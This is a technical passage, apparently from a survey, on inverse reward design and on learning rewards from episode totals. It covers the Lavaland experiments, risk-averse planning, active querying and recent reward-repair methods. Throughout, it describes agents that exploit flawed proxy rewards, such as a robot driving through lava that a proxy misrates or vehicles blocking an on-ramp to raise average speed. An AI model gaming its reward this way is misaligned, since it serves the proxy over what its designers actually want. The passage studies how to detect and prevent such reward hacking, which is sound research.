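| −1 | −20 | 4 | 7 | 21% | 2% |
| −1 | +20 | 4 | 7 | 21% | 2% |

The robot becomes fairly sure about grass but learns nothing about lava. Half of the probability stays on −20 and half on +20, as in the prior. If the designer had written a lava weight of 0, the result would be the same, because the lava weight makes no difference in training.

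The dirt route has a true total of 4 in every row, so the four candidates have the same numerator and differ only in the normalizing constant $\tilde Z(w)$. In the last two rows, the designer could have achieved 7 with a proxy that favours the grass route, so she would be unlikely to choose this one. The constant also prevents the inference from favouring rewards just because they are large. Raising the target's reward to 100 would add 90 to the totals of both routes, and the increase would cancel.

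### Two ways to approximate the constant

The constant is hard to compute because the integral covers all possible proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find the behavior it would produce. Six weights with ten possible values each would require a million planning problems.

In their first approximation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a random sample of proxies, plan with each one and add up the results. They found that including the candidate $w$ itself in the sum helped.

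The second approximation replaces the integral over proxies with one over all possible trajectories:

$$\hat P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \left( \frac{\exp(w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\int \exp(w^\top \phi(\tau))\, d\tau} \right)^{\beta} P(w).$$

The fraction is the likelihood that maximum-entropy IRL, a standard version of the method, assigns to one demonstration with features $\tilde\phi$. Raising it to the power $\beta$ is equivalent to observing $\beta$ such demonstrations. The robot therefore optimizes the proxy in the training environment, treats the resulting behaviour as $\beta$ demonstrations from the designer, and runs IRL on them. This works as an approximation because IRD uses the proxy only as evidence about which behaviour is good in the training environment.

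### Planning for the worst case

The robot still needs a rule for choosing actions given a distribution over rewards. Suppose that in a new environment the direct path to the target crosses two squares of lava, while a detour has six dirt steps. In the example above, lava is worth 0 on average, so the direct path has an expected total of 10 and the detour 4. A robot that maximizes expected reward therefore drives through the lava. Maximizing expected reward is equivalent to planning with the average weights, so it ignores the uncertainty around them.

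Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use risk-averse planning instead. They sample a set $W$ of weights from the posterior and judge each trajectory by the worst of them. In the worst case the direct path has a total of −30, so the robot takes the detour. The robot can take the worst case once for the whole trajectory or separately at every step:

$$\max_\tau \min_{w \in W} w^\top \phi(\tau) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\tau \sum_t \min_{w \in W} w^\top \phi(s_t).$$

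The per-step version is more cautious because it can use different weights at different steps. Suppose there are two samples, one with lava at −20 and ice at +20, and the other with these values reversed. A path that crosses one lava square and one ice square totals 0 under both samples, so its worst case over the whole trajectory is 0. The per-step version takes the worst value for each square, which is −20 both times, so its worst case is −40.

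In preliminary tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the per-step version was substantially more robust. They suspect this is because the robot has only a limited number of samples. The trajectory-wide version works only if a single sample contains the worst case for every type of terrain. If ten unknown terrains each independently have a 50 per cent chance of being bad, only about one sample in a thousand has all ten bad, so 100 samples would probably miss that case. The per-step version only needs each terrain to be bad in at least one sample. It also leaves an ordinary reward for each state, whereas the trajectory-wide minimum generally can't be split into step rewards and requires a different planning method.

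Risk-averse planning needs a reference point as well. Suppose action 1 is worth 10 under one sample and 2 under another, while action 2 is worth 1 and 3. The worst cases are 2 and 1, so the robot chooses action 1. If we measure rewards relative to action 2, action 1 is worth 9 and −1 and action 2 is always worth 0, so the robot chooses action 2. Maximizing expected reward doesn't need a reference point, because shifting all the features leaves the order of the actions unchanged.

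Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points: the starting state, the average features from training, and a measure of how much reward is available in the environment overall. The average features worked best, probably because the test environments were similar to the training ones. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

### Lavaland

They tested IRD in Lavaland, a simulated grid with dirt, grass, lava and a target. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. There were four conditions:

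| Condition | What the robot observes | What goes wrong with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator for each terrain, including lava | Lava is absent in training, so its weight is arbitrary |
| Reward hacking | Three indicators from each of two sensors | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Hidden terrain, raw observations | 50 numbers whose distribution depends on the terrain | A linear model fitted to the known terrains gives lava an arbitrary value |
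| Hidden terrain, classifier | The output of a classifier for dirt, grass and target | The classifier has to label lava as one of these |

The researchers chose the proxy at random in the first two conditions. In the other two, they wanted rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. For raw observations, they fitted a linear regression to 1,000 samples of these terrains. With the classifier, they used the three rewards as weights on its output.

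The experiments compared IRD, using each of the two approximations, with a robot that optimized the proxy literally, measuring how often the robot entered lava. IRD reduced both side effects and reward hacking. In the reward-hacking condition, both sensors are correct in training, so shifting weight from one to the other would have produced the same behaviour. The robot therefore can't tell which sensor to trust, so it goes to a target on which both agree.

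The results with raw observations were essentially the same as in the two simple conditions, even though the robot had no indicator for lava. The classifier condition was much harder for all methods. Each map contains several lava squares, and the classifier has a fair chance of labeling at least one of them as a target. IRD also has a harder inference problem here because the classifier transforms the observations non-linearly.

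These experiments show that the idea works in principle, but the comparison is quite favourable to the method. A robot that never moved would also avoid all lava, so the measure can't show how much the caution reduces useful behaviour. The researchers had also used the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions to choose their planning method. In the side-effect condition, a simple rule to avoid any terrain absent from training would probably work just as well.

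IRD has a clearer advantage over such a rule when a feature is familiar but never affected a decision. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that buys flights for Alice, who would pay 5 dollars to avoid a layover and 3 dollars to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right flight in training, a nonstop one for 7 dollars. Because the program never wrongly picked an overnight flight, she forgets to penalize them, and it later buys a cheap one. A novelty detector might not flag that flight as unusual, while IRD would remain uncertain about the weight on overnight flights.

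### What the model leaves out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that risk-averse planning avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad, so a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expect that fixing this will require asking the designer follow-up questions. They also note that inference requires solving planning problems explicitly, which takes a lot of computation in complex environments.

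IRD is also limited because its candidate rewards are all linear, so it can't find a true reward that isn't linear. For instance, if the robot observed terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what the designer wants.

They also use one simple model of designer error and no human subjects. The model treats errors as random, but real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

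The central assumption can also do harm if the proxy fails in training. In the example with two routes, suppose the designer accidentally swaps the rewards for dirt and grass. The robot then takes the grass route in training, and with $\beta = 1$ the inference puts 95 per cent of the probability on a grass reward of −1, although the true one is −3. A lower $\beta$ makes the robot less confident in this mistake, but it also learns less from good proxies. IRD therefore works best when the designer has tested the reward and fixed any bad behaviour she saw.

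### One reward for each environment

A designer usually tests a reward in several environments, and a change that fixes one can break another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment, which they call independent reward design. They then multiply the IRD likelihoods of all the proxies to infer one common reward:

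$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, \tilde M_i).$$

Here $\theta$ is a candidate for the true reward and $\tilde\theta_i$ is the proxy for environment $\tilde M_i$. The formula assumes that the designer writes each proxy without regard to the others.

Suppose the right route in one environment takes two dirt steps to avoid one grass step, so grass must be more than twice as bad as dirt. In another, the right route crosses one grass step to save four dirt steps, so grass must be less than four times as bad. A designer might write a proxy reward that makes grass ten times as bad as dirt in the first environment, and one that makes them equally bad in the second. Each proxy works only in the environment she wrote it for. Together, they imply that the true ratio is between two and four, at least if the designer makes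 no mistakes.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method with people, who set the reward weights with sliders. In the first study, 30 participants designed rewards for five grid environments. In the second, 60 participants designed them for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Each participant tried both independent design and the usual joint design, which uses one reward for all environments. Across the two studies, participants found independent design much easier, and it took 51.4 per cent less time on average. The rewards inferred from it also led to 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments.

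Some of this improvement could have come from the inference rather than from writing rewards separately. Ratner and colleagues therefore applied IRD to the jointly designed rewards too. This reduced the regret from joint design, but independent design still did significantly better.

Further experiments on the grid tested when the method helps. The gains were smaller, averaging 25.7 per cent less time and 43.6 per cent less regret. Independent design worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two, the trade-offs were easy under either method, and with all five, each separate task was about as hard as the joint one. The time savings were significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

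The feasible set here is the set of all rewards that produce the desired route in an environment. When this set was large, participants found a suitable reward faster, but regret in new environments was higher because a large set leaves more uncertainty about the true reward.

These are the most direct tests of IRD with human designers among the early papers, and the gains are substantial. But the participants saw the desired trajectory and only had to reproduce it. A real designer must first decide what the robot should do and may forget something, which is the problem IRD was meant to solve. Ratner and colleagues also planned with the average of the posterior, so their results provide little evidence about worst-case planning.

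### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

In active IRD, Mindermann and colleagues' method, the designer answers a series of queries instead of supplying one final proxy. Each query is a small set of reward functions, from which she picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. In the flight example, a query could contain two rewards that both ignore layovers. Optimizing the first leads to a 6-dollar overnight flight, and optimizing the second leads to an 8-dollar daytime flight. Neither is the best flight available, but Alice's choice of the second reward shows that she dislikes overnight flights.

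Ordinary IRD can't get this information because it only learns which proxy is best overall. When a perfect designer chooses among ten proxies, there are ten possible outcomes. Comparing the proxies in pairs can reveal their complete order, out of about 3.6 million possible orders. Small queries also make the normalizing constant easy to compute, since it covers only the few rewards on offer.

The method chooses the query $Q$ with the highest expected information gain,

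$$\mathcal{H}[w \mid Q] - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\, \mathcal{H}[w \mid Q, r^*],$$

where $w$ is the designer's answer and $\mathcal{H}$ is its entropy. The first term is high if the robot can't predict the answer. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew the true reward. If Alice is indifferent between two flights, for example, her answer is unpredictable but reveals nothing about which reward is right, so the gain is zero.

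Two complete reward functions can be hard to compare when they differ in many ways. Mindermann and colleagues therefore also use feature queries, in which the designer adjusts one or a few weights while the method fixes the rest at informative values.

They tested the method on simulated flight choices and a navigation task, with 20 queries per experiment. As few as five queries chosen at random from small sets led to less regret in new environments than full IRD, although larger sets were better for the first query. Actively choosing the queries improved the results further.

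The designer always chose between linear rewards, but the method could also infer a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features. When the inference was wrongly limited to linear true rewards, its uncertainty became low but its regret was still high. This is a serious concern for IRD in general, because a robot that has ruled out the true reward may not act cautiously.

All the answers in these tests came from simulated designers who followed the IRD likelihood with the same $\beta$ that the inference assumed. Real designers won't match the model so well. Active IRD also doesn't solve the lava problem. If no training trajectory touches lava, no question about training behaviour can reveal lava's weight, so Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing new training environments to reveal it.

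### Recent work on unreliable proxies

Papers from 2025 and 2026 seem to cite IRD more often than they test it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists IRD among the remedies for reward hacking but proposes a different one, a robust training objective for proxies that correlate with the true reward.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* objects that IRD assumes a proxy that already leads to near-optimal behaviour, and this isn't the case in the environments it studies. A reward for average traffic speed, for example, could lead vehicles to block a motorway on-ramp. The paper's method, PBRR, keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction:

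$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

PBRR trains an agent on the current reward and asks a person to compare the agent's trajectories with those of a reference policy. If the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, training keeps the correction for both trajectories close to zero. Otherwise, it tends to lower the reward of the worse trajectory rather than raise that of the better one, because many harmful proxies reward bad behaviour too highly. PBRR matched or outperformed the other methods in its tests and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons were simulated, but the result suggests that when a proxy fails badly in training, new feedback is more useful than a better interpretation of the proxy.

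Bayesian inference over rewards has also been applied to language models. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a distribution over the reward functions that could explain a model's behaviour, and treats a wide distribution as a sign of ambiguity. Its evidence is the model's behaviour rather than a written reward, so it is closer to IRL than to IRD.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) also proposes acting cautiously when the reward is uncertain. Its method gives less weight to a reward when several value networks disagree about an action or when human ratings of it vary. In experiments with simulated annotators, Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking. But the method assumes that disagreement is high wherever the reward is wrong. Networks trained on the same mistaken proxy may all agree, as may annotators who overlook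 the same problem. IRD's uncertainty comes instead from all the other rewards that would have led to the same training behaviour.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats the proxy as a message that carries a limited number of bits about the true reward. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that optimizes a fixed reward for outcomes will do worse than an agent that acts without any information, unless the message is impractically long. Simple or random behaviour is safe in this model because only a competent agent can cause a catastrophe.

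Replacing the proxy with the average of an IRD posterior wouldn't avoid this problem, since that average is also a fixed reward function. The worst case over a fixed set of samples is a fixed function of the trajectory too, though it's less clear whether such a cautious objective meets the theorem's conditions. Inference can make better use of what the designer has already revealed, and asking the designer questions, as in active IRD, can provide more information. But if Marklund and colleagues are right, no practical number of questions would make a fixed objective safe for an extremely capable agent, and its designers would have to limit its capabilities instead.

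## How inverse reward design and learning from totals compare

Inverse reward design and learning from totals both involve two rewards, one that expresses what somebody wants and one that an agent trains on. This distinction goes back to the reward design problem of Singh and colleagues, in which a fitness function scores the behaviour that a chosen reward produces. Sorg and colleagues studied how to compute the best reward, and both papers appeared in 2010. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build on both in their work on inverse reward design. Ren and colleagues cite Sorg and colleagues for the idea of making reward design part of the agent's own trial and error, so that the agent keeps refining its learned reward as new totals arrive.

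A learner that receives totals is given samples of the fitness function and has to find a reward to train on, whereas in IRD the learner is given the reward somebody wrote for training and has to find the fitness function. This is why "proxy reward" can refer to both the output of Ren and colleagues' method and the input to IRD.

### Two kinds of evidence about the same weights

Both methods usually assume that a trajectory's total is linear in its features, $G(\tau) = w^\top \phi(\tau)$. The visit counts that Efroni and colleagues use in their regression are one choice of features. The learner wants the weights $w$. With totals, each episode $k$ provides one noisy measurement of them:

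$$y_k = w^\top \phi(\tau_k) + \varepsilon_k.$$

In IRD, the observation is a complete reward function $\tilde w$, with the likelihood

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}.$$

The proxy's own weights appear here only through $\tilde\phi$, the average features of the behaviour they produce in training.

An exact total therefore gives an equation, while a proxy from a perfect designer gives inequalities. In the IRD example with two routes, the robot took six dirt steps rather than three grass steps. If the designer made no mistake, $6w_D \ge 3w_G$, so grass is at least twice as bad as dirt. In the regression example, the three totals gave exact values of −1 for dirt and −3 for grass.

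| | Learning from totals | Inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | One number per trajectory | One reward function and its training environment |
| What the learner trusts | The number, up to noise | The behaviour the proxy produces in training |
| What stays open | How the total divides among steps | Weights that didn't affect the behaviour in training |
| An ideal observation gives | An equation | Inequalities |

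The methods can also correct different errors. If the designer accidentally swaps the rewards for dirt and grass, IRD can become confident in the swapped rewards, but a single total would expose the mistake. For the trajectory with five dirt steps, the swapped reward predicts −15, but the evaluator reports −5. A learner that relies on totals can't detect that the evaluator is scoring the wrong thing, because it has nothing to compare the totals with.

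### Lava in the regression

The three trajectories in the regression example contain no lava. Adding lava as a fourth unknown adds a column of zeros to the visit counts, so lava's reward $r_L$ appears in the ridge objective only through the penalty $\lambda r_L^2$. The estimate of $r_L$ is therefore zero, however many lava-free episodes the learner collects.

This zero looks like any other estimate, but here it is dangerous. Dirt has a reward of −1, so a robot that plans with these numbers prefers lava to dirt. This preference depends only on where zero falls on the evaluator's scale. If the evaluator instead gave every terrain a value between 0 and 10, zero would be the worst possible value, and the same method would avoid lava.

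Bayesian regression shows what is missing. If the rewards have independent normal priors centred on zero and the noise is normal, the average of the posterior is the ridge estimate. But the posterior also has a width. The totals don't depend on $r_L$, so

$$P(r_D, r_G, r_T, r_L \mid y) \propto P(y \mid r_D, r_G, r_T)\, P(r_D, r_G, r_T)\, P(r_L),$$

and lava keeps its prior. The same happened in the IRD example with two routes, and it would have happened even if the designer had deliberately written −20 for lava as a precaution.

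Neither result holds if the prior links the terrains' rewards. Suppose the rewards for grass and lava each have a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, with a correlation of 0.5. Learning that grass's reward is −3 then moves lava's mean to −1.5 and reduces its standard deviation to about 8.7. A neural network makes a similar link without anyone choosing it, because its estimate for lava depends on how it fits the other terrains.

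Efroni and colleagues' method does measure the uncertainty about lava. Its margin of error is proportional to $\sqrt{x^\top A_k^{-1} x}$. With $\lambda = 1$ and a hundred copies of each trajectory, this factor is about 0.02 for a dirt step and still 1 for a lava step. But their optimistic algorithm adds the margin to the estimated value, which makes lava more attractive, whereas the worst-case planner of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoids it. Each choice suits its setting. Efroni and colleagues assume that step rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the learner gets another total after every episode, so a bad experiment loses a limited amount of reward and provides information. The IRD robot gets no further feedback, and lava may destroy it.

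One total would be enough to work out the reward for lava. If a path with three dirt steps, one lava step and the target has a total of −13, then lava is worth −20, given the known rewards for dirt and the target. But an agent has to cross the lava to produce that total, perhaps in a simulator.

### Absolute reward levels

Totals can show how much a whole episode is worth, which IRD generally can't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the IRD posterior doesn't change if we add the same vector to the features of every training trajectory. Only differences between trajectories affect the posterior, so the target's reward cancels out if every training trajectory reaches it.

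This matters when the robot can also stay where it is, for a total of 0. Suppose the target is 12 dirt steps away. With the values from the three totals, the trip's total is $-12 + 10 = -2$, so the robot should stay. IRD can't determine this from a training environment in which every route reached the target. If staying had been an option in training and the proxy had sent the robot on a six-step trip, a perfect designer's choice of that proxy would show that the target is worth at least six dirt steps, but not whether it is worth 12.

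The scale of the rewards is also uncertain in IRD. The likelihood depends on $\beta$ and $w$ only through their product, so doubling all the rewards and halving $\beta$ leaves it unchanged. A careful designer with weak preferences therefore looks the same as a careless one with strong preferences, unless the prior or other evidence distinguishes them.

Real evaluators may not provide this advantage. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) cites evidence that people reward and punish a robot for how well it does relative to their expectations. Suppose the evaluator of the three trajectories expected a total of 2 and reports only the difference. The scores are then 1, 0 and −7 instead of 3, 2 and −5, and least squares returns −1.4 for dirt, −3.8 for grass and 10.4 for the target. The learner could fit the expectation as an extra constant, which requires at least one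 more trajectory. But it then can't separate that constant from a value that every episode shares, so it can't recover the absolute level. If expectations rise as the robot improves, a single constant isn't enough.

### Feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues describe many kinds of feedback with one formula. A person chooses an option $c$ from a set $C$, and a grounding function $\psi$ links each option to a distribution over robot trajectories. The person is more likely to choose an option if its trajectories have a higher true total:

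$$P(c \mid w, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \psi(c)}[G(\tau)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \psi(c')}[G(\tau)]\right)}.$$

They call this a reward-rational choice. The options can be implicit, as when someone switches off a robot instead of letting it continue.

| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two trajectories | The trajectory itself |
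| Switching off | Switch off or do nothing | The robot stops where it is, or carries on |
| Praise or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |
| Proxy reward | All proxies the designer could have written | The robot's behaviour in training under that proxy |

The last row gives the IRD likelihood exactly. A total doesn't fit as easily. An evaluator who reports a 3 has chosen a number, but a 3 doesn't correspond to any particular trajectory, and no number has a higher reward than another. The nearest equivalent is a person who tries to report accurately:

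$$P(y \mid w, \tau) \propto \exp\left(-\beta\,(y - G(\tau))^2\right).$$

This is normal noise with variance $1/(2\beta)$, so maximizing the likelihood is the same as least squares. The distribution has the same exponential form, but the evaluator is maximizing accuracy instead of reward. Praise and punishment do fit the original formula because they compare the robot's trajectory with an expected one. Extending this to a ten-point scale would require a reference trajectory for each score, and the learner seldom knows which trajectories the evaluator has in mind. Jeon and colleagues don't claim that their formula covers all feedback, and numerical totals aren't among their examples.

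They also propose, but don't test, a kind of feedback that would complement totals. The person watches a trajectory and picks the segment of a given length with the highest reward. This shows where in the episode the reward was highest, but gives no absolute values. After the first two totals in the terrain example, the possible rewards formed a line, with the target worth $4 - 6r_D$. Suppose the person picks the final step of trajectory 1 as its best single step, and that step is also on dirt. The target's reward then can't be negative, which rules out every solution with a dirt reward above ⅔.

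### The worst reward in the feasible set

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, drop the probabilities and treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward. The feasible set contains every reward that meets all the constraints. The framework accepts almost any constraint, so totals and proxy rewards both fit, though neither is among the paper's listed examples.

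They object that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and act as if it were the true one. They first ask what the reward is for. Let $L(r, x)$ be the loss from output $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. Their method chooses

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r, x),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the feasible set. The worst-case loss that remains measures how uninformative the feedback is for that purpose.

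In the terrain example, suppose the learner has only the first two totals and knows that grass is worth between −3 and 0. Dirt is then worth between −1 and 0.5. If the learner has to predict the total of the detour with eight dirt steps and one grass step, that total is $4r_D + 3$, which lies between −1 and 5. The best prediction is 2, which is wrong by at most 3, while a prediction from an arbitrary candidate could be wrong by 6. But the same two totals are enough to predict the total of the path with six dirt steps exactly, because it is 4 under every candidate.

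Lazzati and Metelli's experiment has the same structure. A simulated person values three kinds of object on a road, and the learner has to estimate how much she prefers one driving policy to another. After six pieces of feedback, the difference could still be anything from −0.62 to 1.02 across the feasible set of rewards. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, while an arbitrary reward from the set could have been wrong by 1.64. The true difference was 0.39. The example is small, and it mainly shows that the feedback was too weak for the question, since the learner couldn't even be sure which policy she preferred.

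For planning, they define the loss as regret, the gap between a plan's total and the best possible total under the same reward. The planner of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needs a reference point because it compares totals under different rewards. Regret doesn't need one, because a constant added to every total cancels out.

But regret can reverse the decision about lava. In the earlier example, the direct path crosses two lava squares, the detour has six dirt steps, and lava may be worth −20 or +20.

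| | Total if lava is −20 | Total if lava is +20 | Worst total | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | −30 | 50 | −30 | 34 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 4 | 46 |

A planner that maximizes the worst total takes the detour, while one that minimizes the largest regret drives through the lava, because missing a possible 50 counts as a loss of 46. If the regret-minimizing planner can randomize, it takes the direct path about 58 per cent of the time. Minimizing regret therefore makes the robot less likely to avoid a pot of gold, a weakness of the original planner, but it sacrifices the protection that IRD was meant to provide. If lava can only be worth between −20 and 0, the detour's largest regret falls to 6 and both planners take it. So when neither totals nor proxies provide evidence about a terrain, the assumed range of its reward largely determines what the robot does. For unfamiliar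 terrain that could destroy the robot, maximizing the worst total seems better.

### Using both kinds of evidence

A proxy can rule out some rewards that the totals allow. Suppose the designer tested her reward in an environment where the robot could walk four dirt steps to the target or wander over eight, and it went straight there. If she is a perfect designer, this implies $4r_D \ge 8r_D$, so dirt can't be worth more than 0. Together with the two totals and the limits on grass, this constraint puts the detour's total between −1 and 3 instead of −1 and 5. It also rules out the ridge solution, in which dirt was worth +0.63 and the robot had an incentive to keep walking. The proxy and the totals together still give no information about lava.

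With noisy feedback, the learner can multiply the likelihoods instead:

$$P(w \mid y, \tilde w) \propto P(w) \cdot \prod_k \exp\left(-\frac{(y_k - w^\top \phi(\tau_k))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \cdot \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}.$$

This requires the totals and the proxy to be independent given the true reward. If the designer looked at the totals before writing the proxy, the two aren't independent, and the formula counts some of the evidence twice.

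None of the works discussed here combines totals with IRD in this way, so the example and the formula are reasoning, not reported results. The closest case is an illustration by Jeon and colleagues in which a simulated robot arm has to trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They began with 1,371 candidate rewards and a proxy that worked in two training environments. Many of the remaining candidates behaved differently in two test environments. After one improved trajectory and one comparison, all the remaining candidates produced the right trajectory in all four environments. This is a single case they constructed themselves, but it shows how later feedback can resolve ambiguity that a proxy leaves.

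The person's choice between kinds of feedback can also be informative. In another simulation by Jeon and colleagues, the person could either correct the robot's path or switch it off. A robot that took the unused option into account ended up with less regret, provided the person chose sensibly. If the person chose at random, treating the choice as informative greatly increased the robot's regret. Someone who can either score an episode or rewrite the reward faces a similar choice.

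### A shared posterior for several kinds of feedback

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) scales this idea up to neural networks. The method learns one reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, in which a supervisor ends the episode. One network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action. Each kind of feedback has its own likelihood, so the designer doesn't have to decide by hand how much a demonstration should count relative to a comparison.

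Their ratings are the closest thing to totals, but they carry less information. Each trajectory gets a score from 1 to $K$, with probability

$$P(y = k \mid \tau) = F(c_k - G(\tau)) - F(c_{k-1} - G(\tau)),$$

where $F$ is the sigmoid function and the $c_k$ are thresholds between scores. With thresholds at 0 and 4, for example, a trajectory with a total of 3 gets the middle of three scores about 68 per cent of the time. The learner can fit the thresholds too, so the scores don't have to be evenly spaced. But raising every total and every threshold by 5 leaves all the probabilities the same. Ratings with fitted thresholds therefore lose the absolute level that exact totals provide.

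Baur and colleagues tested the method in three grid tasks and three simulated control tasks. Combining all four kinds of feedback gave the best or nearly the best policy in four of the six tasks, but demonstrations alone did better in a lunar landing task. In the grid tasks, the combination kept at least 90 per cent of its performance when comparisons, ratings or stops didn't match the assumed model, while a learner that relied on one kind of feedback could lose up to 90 per cent. When demonstrations didn't match the model, the combination kept only 38 to 50 per cent.

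Part of the advantage of combining kinds of feedback comes from having more feedback in total. When the total amount was held equal, using only one informative kind often beat a mixture in the grid tasks, but mixtures did at least as well as the best single kind in the control tasks. All the feedback was simulated.

MAVRL accepts any feedback with a known likelihood. Totals would be easy to add, since they only require the squared-error term. A proxy is harder because $\tilde Z(w)$ involves planning with every alternative proxy. The approximation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoids this by treating the proxy's training behaviour as a set of demonstrations, for which MAVRL already has a likelihood. However, demonstrations did the most damage when they didn't match the model, so a proxy that behaved badly in training could probably do the same.

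### Learning a proxy from totals

The two methods could also run in sequence. A learner would estimate step rewards from totals in one environment, and a robot in another environment would treat that estimate as a proxy reward and apply IRD to it. This is appealing because the learned reward, like a hand-written one, is reliable only in situations similar to those it came from.

But IRD assumes that somebody chose the proxy for the behaviour it produces, whereas least squares fits it to the totals. A reward that fits the totals can still produce bad behaviour. With the first two totals, ridge regression gave +0.63 for dirt. In the environment where the robot can reach the target in four or eight dirt steps, this reward makes it take the longer route. IRD would infer that the longer route is good and that dirt has a positive reward, although its true reward is −1. The two totals left −1 possible,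 but the extra inference step would almost rule it out.

The closest precedent for applying IRD to a reward learned from totals is the raw-observation test in Lavaland, where IRD worked with a proxy fitted by linear regression. That regression used terrain samples with known rewards, not totals, so the proxy was accurate on every terrain in the training environment. The test shows that IRD can work with a fitted reward when the fit is good, but it doesn't cover cases where the data don't determine the step rewards.

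If the totals are still available, planning cautiously with the posterior from the regression is better than using IRD. That posterior already includes the uncertainty about lava and about how each total divides among the steps, and it keeps the absolute level of the reward. IRD becomes useful when somebody passes on the learned reward without its data, as a company might with a reward model. But IRD assumes that the reward was chosen based on the behaviour it produces, so somebody should first train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and reject the reward if the behaviour is bad.
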